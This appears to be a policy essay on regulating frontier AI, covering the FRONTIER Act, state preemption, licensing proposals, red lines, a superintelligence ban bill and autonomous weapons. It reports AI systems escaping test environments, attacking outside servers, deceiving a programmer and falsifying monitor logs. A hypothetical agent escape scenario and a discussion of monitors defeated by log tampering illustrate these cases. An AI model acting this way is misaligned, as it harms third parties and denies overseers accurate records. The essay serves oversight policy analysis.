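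The government has other ways to put pressure on a company. In June it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concerns that users could jailbreak them. *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes this as an export control directive. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so on 12 June it cut off everyone's access to both models. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, except for Mythos 5 users outside the United States. The episode shows that developers have reason to take an official "request" seriously. But export controls restrict who may use a model, so they are poorly suited to dealing with one that misbehaves in its developer's own test.

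### The argument over voluntary rules

The administration argues mainly that regulation would be too costly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity while keeping the country's lead in AI, and the order rejects "overly burdensome regulation". When several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace in September, Trump replied that strong regulation would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

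Clayton has made a more careful case for candid conversations that keep the government informed at each step without holding developers back. His approach has some merit, since a company may tell an official more if the official cannot use the information in a lawsuit, and NSA specialists can change a classified test much faster than Congress can amend a statute.

The objection to a voluntary system is that it has the least influence over the companies that most need watching. It also penalises those that cooperate, since handing over a model for a month gives rivals time to catch up. According to Slaughter and May, the White House withdrew an earlier version of the order in May over fears that it would block innovation, then cut the review period from 90 days to 30 to meet industry's concerns. Companies also have little protection against arbitrary decisions. Slaughter and May warn that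 developers may not be able to see where the classified threshold lies, and that decisions may depend on a few officials' personalities.

Clayton's argument supports confidentiality for reports and leniency for companies that report promptly, but not letting companies choose whether to report. A legislature can require a report and still protect its contents, as the main federal bill would do.

### The FRONTIER Act

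Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with four other members from both parties. One of them, the Republican Erin Houchin, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment. She said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

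The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts developers into three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one before. The monetary thresholds apply to a company and its affiliates together over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
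| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report quarterly on risks from internal use; register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a government-licensed assessor for continuous review |

A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a framework or hire an auditor. Investors do fund such companies. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions Safe Superintelligence, a start-up worth about $32 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a trigger based on spending alone, which would close this gap.

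The compute threshold has a different fault. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would review it at least every two years. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that the under secretary could only raise it. As training becomes more efficient, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same level of danger.

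#### Licensed assessors

The bill calls the assessors independent verification organisations. To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit a plan of its methods to the under secretary and show that it was independent of the AI industry. A very large developer would hire a licensed organisation and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the assessor would report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company could not withhold an unwelcome report. The review would cover the company's internal use of its models as well as the models it releases.

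The under secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the fault and the company had failed to fix it. This would discourage assessors from approving everything to please a client. It may also encourage them to recommend every conceivable repair, since a long list would help protect their licence.

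The standard for adequate protection is the most questionable part of the scheme. The FRONTIER Act requires enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model brings benefits of $100 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the developer would pass with any annual risk of catastrophe below 1%. Experts can differ about this probability by a factor of a hundred, so the choice of assessor could decide the result. The test also allows a company to justify a danger to strangers by pointing to benefits for its customers.

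#### Incident reports

A developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the under secretary within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell the police within 24 hours. The under secretary would have to keep the reports confidential, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive them.

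*Congress moves at tech pace* notes that a June draft had allowed 15 days, and that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. The federal bill would count any loss of control, a phrase it does not define, whereas California counts a loss of control only if it injures or kills someone.

#### The power to suspend development

The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An assessor that found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding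 and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. It could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

These limits address much of the fear that officials would use a safety law to shut down companies they disliked, but the bill's definition of the risk is looser than its procedure. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a risk can be present today even if the catastrophe is years away. Read literally, this definition would extend the power to almost any model that could foreseeably cause a catastrophe. A court would probably read "imminent" more narrowly, but Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring the harm itself to be near.

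The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make arbitrary intervention harder, but it would conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security its own power to order shutdowns. If Congress passed both, it would have to decide which department was in charge.

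The under secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, and large developers would have a year from enactment to publish their frameworks. The duty to hire an assessor would begin a year after the department licensed the first assessor with the capacity to take on a client.

### State laws and the new Congress

In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have preempted (overridden) state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act grew out of this draft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* called the draft's frontier provisions its most important part for many developers.

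The July bill narrowed the scope of preemption. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning the transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for companies that use AI. Trahan's office wrote that the clause was aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not "new" and so are not preempted.

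The administration had already tried to restrain the states without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation could override laws like Colorado's. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), from the news site Broadband Breakfast, reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to do this. He is surely right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a threat to sue or withhold money can still influence a legislature.

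In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Congress has been less receptive to overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill.

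On 19 November 2026 Trahan's office published a new summary that replaces the July clause with "floor preemption". The federal act would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more than it does. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text had not appeared.

A federal floor, which overrides only weaker state rules, is easy to apply to a single number. It would override California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, which is weaker than the federal 72 hours, but not a state deadline of 48 hours. Whole laws are harder to compare. If a state demanded a stricter audit but allowed more time for incident reports, someone would have to decide whether to judge the law as a package or clause by clause.

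At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argued for one standard across all 50 states because inconsistent rules cost small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument is stronger for other AI laws than for this one, since very few small businesses train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. His group's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 depends on its own assumptions about how much faster firms would adopt AI.

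Fiefia, who plans to reintroduce his bill, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but opposes a broad override of state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the freeze in the June draft. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, and a federal floor would then cause few conflicts with state laws. A floor seems the better approach while nobody knows which rules work, because a state can try a stricter audit or a shorter deadline without waiting for a divided Congress.

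Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November's midterm elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in September. Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would widen incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

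Democrats can pass such a bill in the House on their own. In the Senate they are four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate. To override a Trump veto, they would need two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted, that would take 31 votes beyond their own in the House and 11 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings where both parties are interested, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Republicans who joined the July version to get a uniform standard will be harder to win over with a bill that lets stricter state laws stand.

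### One escape under five sets of rules

Suppose a very large American developer that has signed the EU Code is training a new model, and the training run has already passed 10²⁶ FLOP. During a practice task, an agent running on the model gets past a network block, enters a supplier's file server with a stolen password and falsifies the log of what it did. Nobody is hurt. Staff discover the intrusion on the morning of Monday 1 February 2027. The table gives the most likely reading of each set of rules, treating the July version of the FRONTIER Act as if it were already in force.

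| Rules | Who must hear about it | By when | Who may act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The AI Office, if this is a further version of a model already on the EU market. If it is a new model, arguably nobody before release. | 6 February | The Commission can restrict sales in the EU but has no clear power over the training run. |
| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services, if the falsified log shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. | 16 February | The attorney general can sue if the company fails to report. |
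| New York's RAISE Act | The new office in the Department of Financial Services, on similar grounds. | 4 February | The attorney general can sue if the company fails to report. |
| Current federal policy | Nobody by law, though the Super Intelligence Force expects prompt notice. | No legal deadline | No agency has a specific power to stop the run. |
| FRONTIER Act | The under secretary of commerce, because the developer lost control of the model. | 4 February | The secretary of commerce can suspend the run, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk. |

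If the agent had broken into the server without falsifying the log, the supplier would have suffered the same intrusion, but California would probably not require a report, because nobody was hurt and the model would not have deceived its developer. The FRONTIER Act would still require one, although a lawyer could try to argue that a model still in training is not yet "made available or used" in commerce, as the bill's definition requires.

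Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act requires the developer to tell the supplier, who most needs to change the password. Clayton told Anthropic to help the organisations affected by its agents, but the instruction had no basis in statute. A duty to warn identifiable victims would place very little burden on a developer.

All the deadlines also start only once someone notices the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false homicide tip, so even a 24-hour reporting rule would have left the police uninformed for that whole period. A reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor agents, or it will reward the companies that monitor least carefully.

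Even a prompt report would probably not lead to a suspension. An incident affecting one supplier's server falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the secretary of commerce would need evidence that the same model could soon do something much worse. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill for letting the government see a great deal but act only on large events. The company's licensed assessor could recommend better containment in the meantime, but the company would usually decide when to restart the run.

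## Should some AI research need a licence or be banned?

Under the laws and bills described so far, a developer may train a model unless an official finds a reason to stop it. Under a licensing rule, the developer has to wait until an official agrees. The mildest proposals only require developers to register. Stricter ones require permission to train or release a model, ban certain kinds of research, or ban the most capable systems altogether. The stricter the rule, the more lawmakers need to know in advance about what a model will be able to do.

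### Registration and existing powers

A developer that has to register must tell the government who it is and what it is training, but doesn't need approval before it starts. The United States briefly had a similar requirement. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training, or planning to train, powerful general-purpose models to report on the training, the security of the model weights and the results of red-teaming. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

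Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives presidents wide powers over industry. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the order probably used section 705, which lets a president collect information for national defence. Another section protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president has approved, so rival laboratories could use it to agree on a pace for larger training runs.

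The institute concludes that existing statutes could support parts of a licensing system, but not a full one. In theory, a president could use the Act to allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet safety requirements, but no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Export controls are in active use. They treat showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which helps explain how an export directive could affect Anthropic's American customers in June 2026. But the controls generally exempt software that anyone may download, so they cannot stop a developer from publishing a model's weights.

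Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, read the Defense Production Act more narrowly. They argue that Congress meant it to secure supplies, and that using it to restrict AI would invite a lawsuit. (Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence.) The institute's memo calls similar objections to Biden's order legally dubious. The memo has the better case on reporting, because the Act expressly allows presidents to demand information. But withholding chips to prevent a training run would stretch the Act much further, so Mark and Scher are more persuasive on that point. Congress also renews the Act for only a few years at a time, so any duty based on it could lapse.

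### A licence to train

In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the campaign group ControlAI proposes a new federal regulator to administer three types of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and would have to submit a plan for managing its risks and shutting it down. Data centres capable of more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence for its stated purpose.

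The compute licence would apply much more widely than the training licence. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so about 100 of them would reach the limit of 10¹⁷. Running constantly at full speed, these chips would take 10²⁵ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, to train a model that required a training licence. Many universities would therefore need permission to run computers that pose little danger by themselves. A low limit makes it harder to split a large training run among many small sites, but simply requiring the smaller sites to register would achieve much of the same effect.

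*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a similar division between hardware, training and deployment. Microsoft, for instance, might hold a licence for a data centre, while OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. Alternatively, a government could license only the release and make approval depend on how the developer had trained the model. That would mean less paperwork, but Smith points out that thieves could steal a model from a poorly protected data centre before the developer applied to release it.

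A common objection to licences is that they protect large companies from competition. Smith warns that overly complex rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful firms. A regulator might even find this convenient, because a small number of companies is easier to watch. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, suggest that drug regulation may work partly for this reason.

The usual reply is that only rich companies can afford training runs above the threshold, so the cost of a licence would make little difference to them. This argument works well for the training licence but poorly for the application licence, which would apply to a two-person company selling a booking tool. ControlAI proposes automatic approval for applications that closely resemble licensed ones, but the company would still have to apply. It would be simpler to require a licence only when someone modifies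 a model in a way that adds a dangerous capability.

### Approval step by step

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test a product before taking the next step, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Because the regulator can refuse, the company has a reason to test thoroughly. A company that expects to release more products also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

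A drug company first tests a new molecule on animals. In the United States, the company then needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test the molecule on people. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and Phases II and III examine safety and effectiveness in patients. The company submits the results, and the FDA decides whether the drug may be sold and for which uses. After approval, the FDA can demand further trials, change the warnings or take the drug off the market.

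Aircraft makers need one approval for a design and another to manufacture it. Regulators can also ground an approved design. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people, and let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed its flight-control software.

An AI developer might go through five steps:

1. Application. The developer describes the planned model, the computers it will run on and the tools its agents will have.
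2. Safety case. The developer sets out its argument and evidence that the next stage is safe enough.
3. Review. The regulator's staff look for dangers the developer has left out, and repeat some of the tests.
4. Conditions. The licence might allow tests on a sealed network but forbid internet access, limit the number of agents and expire after a year.
5. Withdrawal. The regulator suspends or cancels the licence if the developer breaks a condition or new evidence undermines the safety case.

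The developer would repeat these steps before training, internal deployment and release, because each stage creates new dangers.

A safety case must start with a precise claim, such as "no agent will reach an outside computer during this test". The developer might argue that the model lacks the necessary skill, that barriers would stop it, or that it would not try. The last argument is the weakest, because a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

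Arguments about barriers need careful checking too. Suppose a network block fails in one run in 100, and a monitor misses one escape in 100. If the two failures are independent, about one run in 10,000 will have an unnoticed escape. An evaluation with 10,000 runs would have a 63% chance of at least one, and OpenAI's July evaluation used tens of thousands of agents. But if every agent that got past the block could also falsify the log the monitor reads, the failures would not be independent, and the same 10,000 runs would produce about 100 unnoticed escapes. A reviewer should therefore ask whether one skill could defeat both barriers.

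American constitutional law affects how a regulator can withdraw a licence. In 1971, the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be liable. But the court has let officials seize diseased food before a hearing. Mark and Scher think a regulator could likewise suspend an AI licence immediately in an emergency. They recommend licences that expire, so that a developer cannot claim a permanent right to one.

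A company might also claim that the regulator had violated equal protection by singling it out. In 2000, the Supreme Court accepted such a claim from a homeowner whose village wanted a 33-foot strip of her land for access but had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. Mark and Scher think an AI developer would be highly unlikely to win such a claim, provided the regulator applies clear standards and documents its reasons.

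### Why a model is harder to approve than a drug

A late-stage drug trial has a defined endpoint, such as whether patients who take a drug for two years have fewer heart attacks than patients who don't. The company knows the disease and the dose, and decides in advance what will count as success. A general-purpose model has no equivalent endpoint. The same model can draft a contract, write software and direct a forklift, and its developer cannot list everything customers will ask of it.

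If 3,000 patients take a drug and none develops liver failure, researchers can be about 95% confident that the true rate in similar patients is below one in 1,000. The same calculation applies to a model that completes 3,000 test runs without an escape, but only for tasks like those in the test. An escape rate below one in 1,000 could still mean up to 1,000 escapes a day if the model performed a million such tasks daily.

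Drug regulators also know where most dangers lie. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have established ways to measure the damage. AI testers, by contrast, tend to examine the disasters they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI red-teaming with bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

An AI product is also hard to define, because customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after approval, while a drug's molecule stays the same. Someone could steal an abandoned model and run it, whereas an abandoned drug usually does no harm. Even in medicine, regulators struggle with follow-up after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further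 studies.

These objections are strong against certifying a general-purpose model as "safe", but weaker against approving a particular activity. A hacking test on a sealed network has a beginning, an end and an observable failure, which is contact with a computer outside the network, so approval is easier to apply to dangerous tests than to releasing a model. Carpenter and Ezell do not consider approval of frontier AI impossible, and expect that better evaluation methods could overcome some of the problems.

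Ball, who favours regulating companies instead of models, objects to having one body judge every risk. An agency that licensed general-purpose models might have to assess medical errors, fraud, hacking and biological weapons, and no staff could be expert in all of them. Congress could address this objection by limiting the agency to a few catastrophic risks and leaving medical products to the FDA. It would have to write that limit into the law, because an agency that expected to be blamed for any harm done by a model it had approved would have a strong reason to widen its review.

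Licensing also risks political capture, because an official who can refuse licences can use that power to reward friends or punish critics. ControlAI proposes a commission whose members serve staggered terms, with neither party holding more than a bare majority. This would help only if a president could not dismiss commissioners at will. ControlAI would also fund the regulator through fees from the companies it regulates, which would spare it annual budget fights but make it depend on their money. Published criteria and a quick appeal to a court would probably protect developers better than the commission's party balance.

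### What US law would allow

No American agency could create such a system on its own authority. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to explicitly grant the power to restrict models or research.

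The agency would then have to write its rules fast enough to keep up with gains in training efficiency. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment often takes 60, and a second White House review can take another 90. These steps total 240 days, excluding the time to draft the rule and answer comments. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability halves in those 240 days. Getting approval for the forms companies would use to supply information can take another 268 days if every step Mark and Scher list takes as long as allowed, though the two processes can overlap.

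Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from public comment and White House review. That would save time, but outsiders would lose a chance to point out mistakes, and a court could still strike down a rule that ignored important evidence. A narrower exemption might let the agency change a technical threshold immediately and take comments afterwards.

Developers could also challenge a licence under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals court sided with him in 1999 but distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. The decision does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which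 nobody reads as a message. They expect courts to treat text that a person produces with a model as that person's speech.

A licence that restricts speech can be lawful if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and if the government has to justify a refusal. Requiring a safety case conflicts with that last condition because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. A regulator could reduce the conflict by targeting conduct, such as breaking into computers, because courts apply a less strict test to rules that do not depend on what someone says.

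Rules against the two main risks would therefore face different tests in court. A rule against giving instructions for biological weapons restricts particular content, so it faces the strictest test, but the government can point to a widely recognised danger. In 2010, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. A rule that keeps agents inside a test network faces a less strict test, but Mark and Scher warned in 2025 that some judges might find loss of control too abstract. The Hugging Face breach has since given government lawyers a concrete example, although nobody died in it.

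### Classifying research

Classification would restrict the spread of ideas as well as models. Mark and Scher cite as a precedent the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a university. An equivalent law for AI would bar laboratories from publishing or presenting the methods it covered without an official's clearance.

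Secrecy has sometimes worked. In 1940, Leo Szilard persuaded physicists to withhold a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite's properties incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But the physicists kept the secret voluntarily, and it is much harder to enforce secrecy on someone who wants to publish.

In 1971, the US government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers and lost. The test from that case requires proof that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". But in 1979, a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

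A paper on a more efficient training method would fall far short of this test, because someone would still have to build a dangerous system with it. Mark and Scher themselves advise against blanket research bans. AI secrets would also be harder to contain than nuclear ones, because a bomb needs rare materials as well as knowledge, while a programmer may be able to try out a new AI method on computers they already own. Classification would hide findings from independent researchers who look for faults in models. If Congress classified any AI research, the best candidates would be detailed instructions for doing something specific and dangerous, such as removing a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

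### Red lines

A red line prohibits a behaviour, capability or use, whatever its benefits. ControlAI proposes that a regulator enforce four red lines, even against models too small to need a training licence.

| ControlAI's prohibition | What a laboratory would have to stop |
|---|---|
| No AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks | Training any model that it expects to cross this line |
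| No AI that improves or develops other AI systems | Using models to write training code, produce training data or grade another model's answers, on a literal reading |
| No AI that leaves its designated environment, or has more outside access than the regulator considers safe | Running agent tests with open internet access, unless the regulator accepts them |
| No "unbounded" AI | Developing a system without a robust safety case that it will remain predictable and controllable |

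The last row corrects an apparent drafting error in ControlAI's text, which would forbid such systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made". Taken literally, that would allow only the systems that nobody could show to be safe.

The prohibition on AI improving AI is too broad. It would stop a laboratory from correcting dangerous behaviour that one model had found in another. Its supporters fear recursive self-improvement that people can no longer follow. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, describes the problem more narrowly as AI developing new AI "instead of humans". But a ban on AI developing new AI without any human input would be easy to evade, because a manager could click "approve" without reading anything. A better rule would require a named employee to approve each major training run, with a written account of what the model had changed.

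The prohibition on leaving an environment has a different weakness. It bans an outcome, so a laboratory may not know it has broken the rule until an agent has escaped. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. To prevent such an event, the regulator would have to turn the prohibition into instructions about network access, monitoring and the number of agents, which are the kind of conditions a licence contains.

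The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Nobel laureates and AI researchers launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Governments would choose what to prohibit, so a laboratory that supported the call would not have to stop anything until they did. The organisers' examples included AI systems that copy themselves without permission and systems that people cannot shut down. If governments prohibited both, a laboratory would have to stop any experiment in which a model could copy itself to outside computers, and could not run a system without a reliable off switch.

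A short list like this is easier for rival governments to accept than a complete licensing system. It also sacrifices few benefits, since hardly any customer wants a product that copies itself without permission. However, it is hard to decide what would count as proof of a violation. A model that copies itself in a simulation might also do so outside it, but a laboratory has to run that experiment to learn whether its safeguards work. The ban should therefore exempt such tests as long as they stay isolated from outside systems.

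### The Sanders–Casar bill

Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the legislation on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In March, he had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which targeted the buildings that house AI computers, not research.

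The bill would require laboratories to pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. They could never develop superintelligence, and individuals who broke that ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

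Penalties like these require a clear definition of superintelligence, but the sponsors changed theirs within three weeks. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar defined it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition could plausibly cover existing models. Axios reported that on the same day OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

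The press release of 23 September narrowed the definition, which no longer covers a system that only equals people. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes it as saying that superintelligence "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. But it does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert, or how to count domains. A model could exceed people in most domains on one list, but in fewer than half on another that counts mathematics as one domain and divides office work into twenty occupations, so a prosecutor would need an official list of tests.

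The ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" would probably affect laboratories sooner. Roll Call lists these characteristics as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Mythos 5 invented identities to deceive a programmer in the British tests, so a literal ban on the capacity to deceive would already cover it. Such a ban might cover almost every capable chatbot, since the skill needed to write a convincing villain also lets a model write convincing lies. A ban on releasing models that repeatedly deceive people during ordinary work would be narrower and easier to test.

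The length of the pause, which the bill's sponsors call temporary, would depend on how fast the government worked. Congress would have to fund the department, the Senate would have to confirm its head, and the department would have to write its rules. If it followed the usual procedure, review and comment alone could take 240 days. A president who disliked AI companies could prolong the pause by delaying the rules, and one who disliked regulation could end it quickly by issuing weak rules.

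A longer pause would mean losing more useful products. Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. A specialised program that predicts protein shapes could presumably continue. Researchers who use general-purpose models would have to wait for better ones, though they could keep using the current ones unless the ban on precursors removed those too. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

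Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. They fear that the work would move abroad, and Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban and to use export controls against foreign development, but the American pause would not be conditional on either. Its effectiveness would depend on how far ahead American laboratories were and whether other governments agreed to verifiable rules.

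*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported in September that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers. The sponsors could reintroduce it in January 2027, but Trump has promised to encourage superintelligence and would almost certainly veto it.

Even if Congress wanted the ban, a definition alone would not be enough to enforce it. Nobody can test whether a model exceeds human ability until a developer has at least partly trained it, and by then the forbidden system may exist. Officials would need to see the plan first, set points during training at which the developer must stop and run tests, and refuse permission to continue if the results came too close to the banned level of ability. The bill's requirement to submit plans before development could cover the first step, but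 the department would have to write the other two into its rules.

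## What rules govern AI that can use or encourage force?

Limits on frontier training don't cover most of the AI systems that could get someone hurt today. A small model can steer an armed drone or a warehouse robot, and an ordinary chatbot can discuss an attack with the person planning it. Governments deal with these systems mainly through older laws on war, product safety, and when someone must warn of a threat. AI weakens an assumption behind each of them. The laws of war depend on a soldier choosing the target, product safety law depends on a manufacturer knowing what its machine will do, and duties to warn depend on a person having heard the threat.

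### Autonomous weapons and the laws of war

An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without anyone approving that particular strike. A person activates the weapon, which then relies on its sensors and a stored description of its targets. The operator may therefore not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely is not autonomous in this sense. An autonomous weapon doesn't have to use AI. For example, warships have for decades carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles.

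International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to these weapons. It has three main rules on attacks:

- Distinction: an attacker may target soldiers and military objects, but not civilians or their property.
- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precaution: an attacker must do what is feasible to spare civilians, including checking the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

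Suppose an army sends a drone to circle a port for three hours and destroy any radar of a certain type. At launch, the only such radar stands on an empty pier, but two hours later a ferry full of passengers docks beside it. The radar is still a lawful target, but the attack may now be disproportionate. To assess that, the drone's software would have to detect the ferry and account for how much the radar matters to the army's plans that afternoon. The commander could have avoided the problem by limiting the flight to ten minutes, or by keeping a link through which someone could call off the attack.

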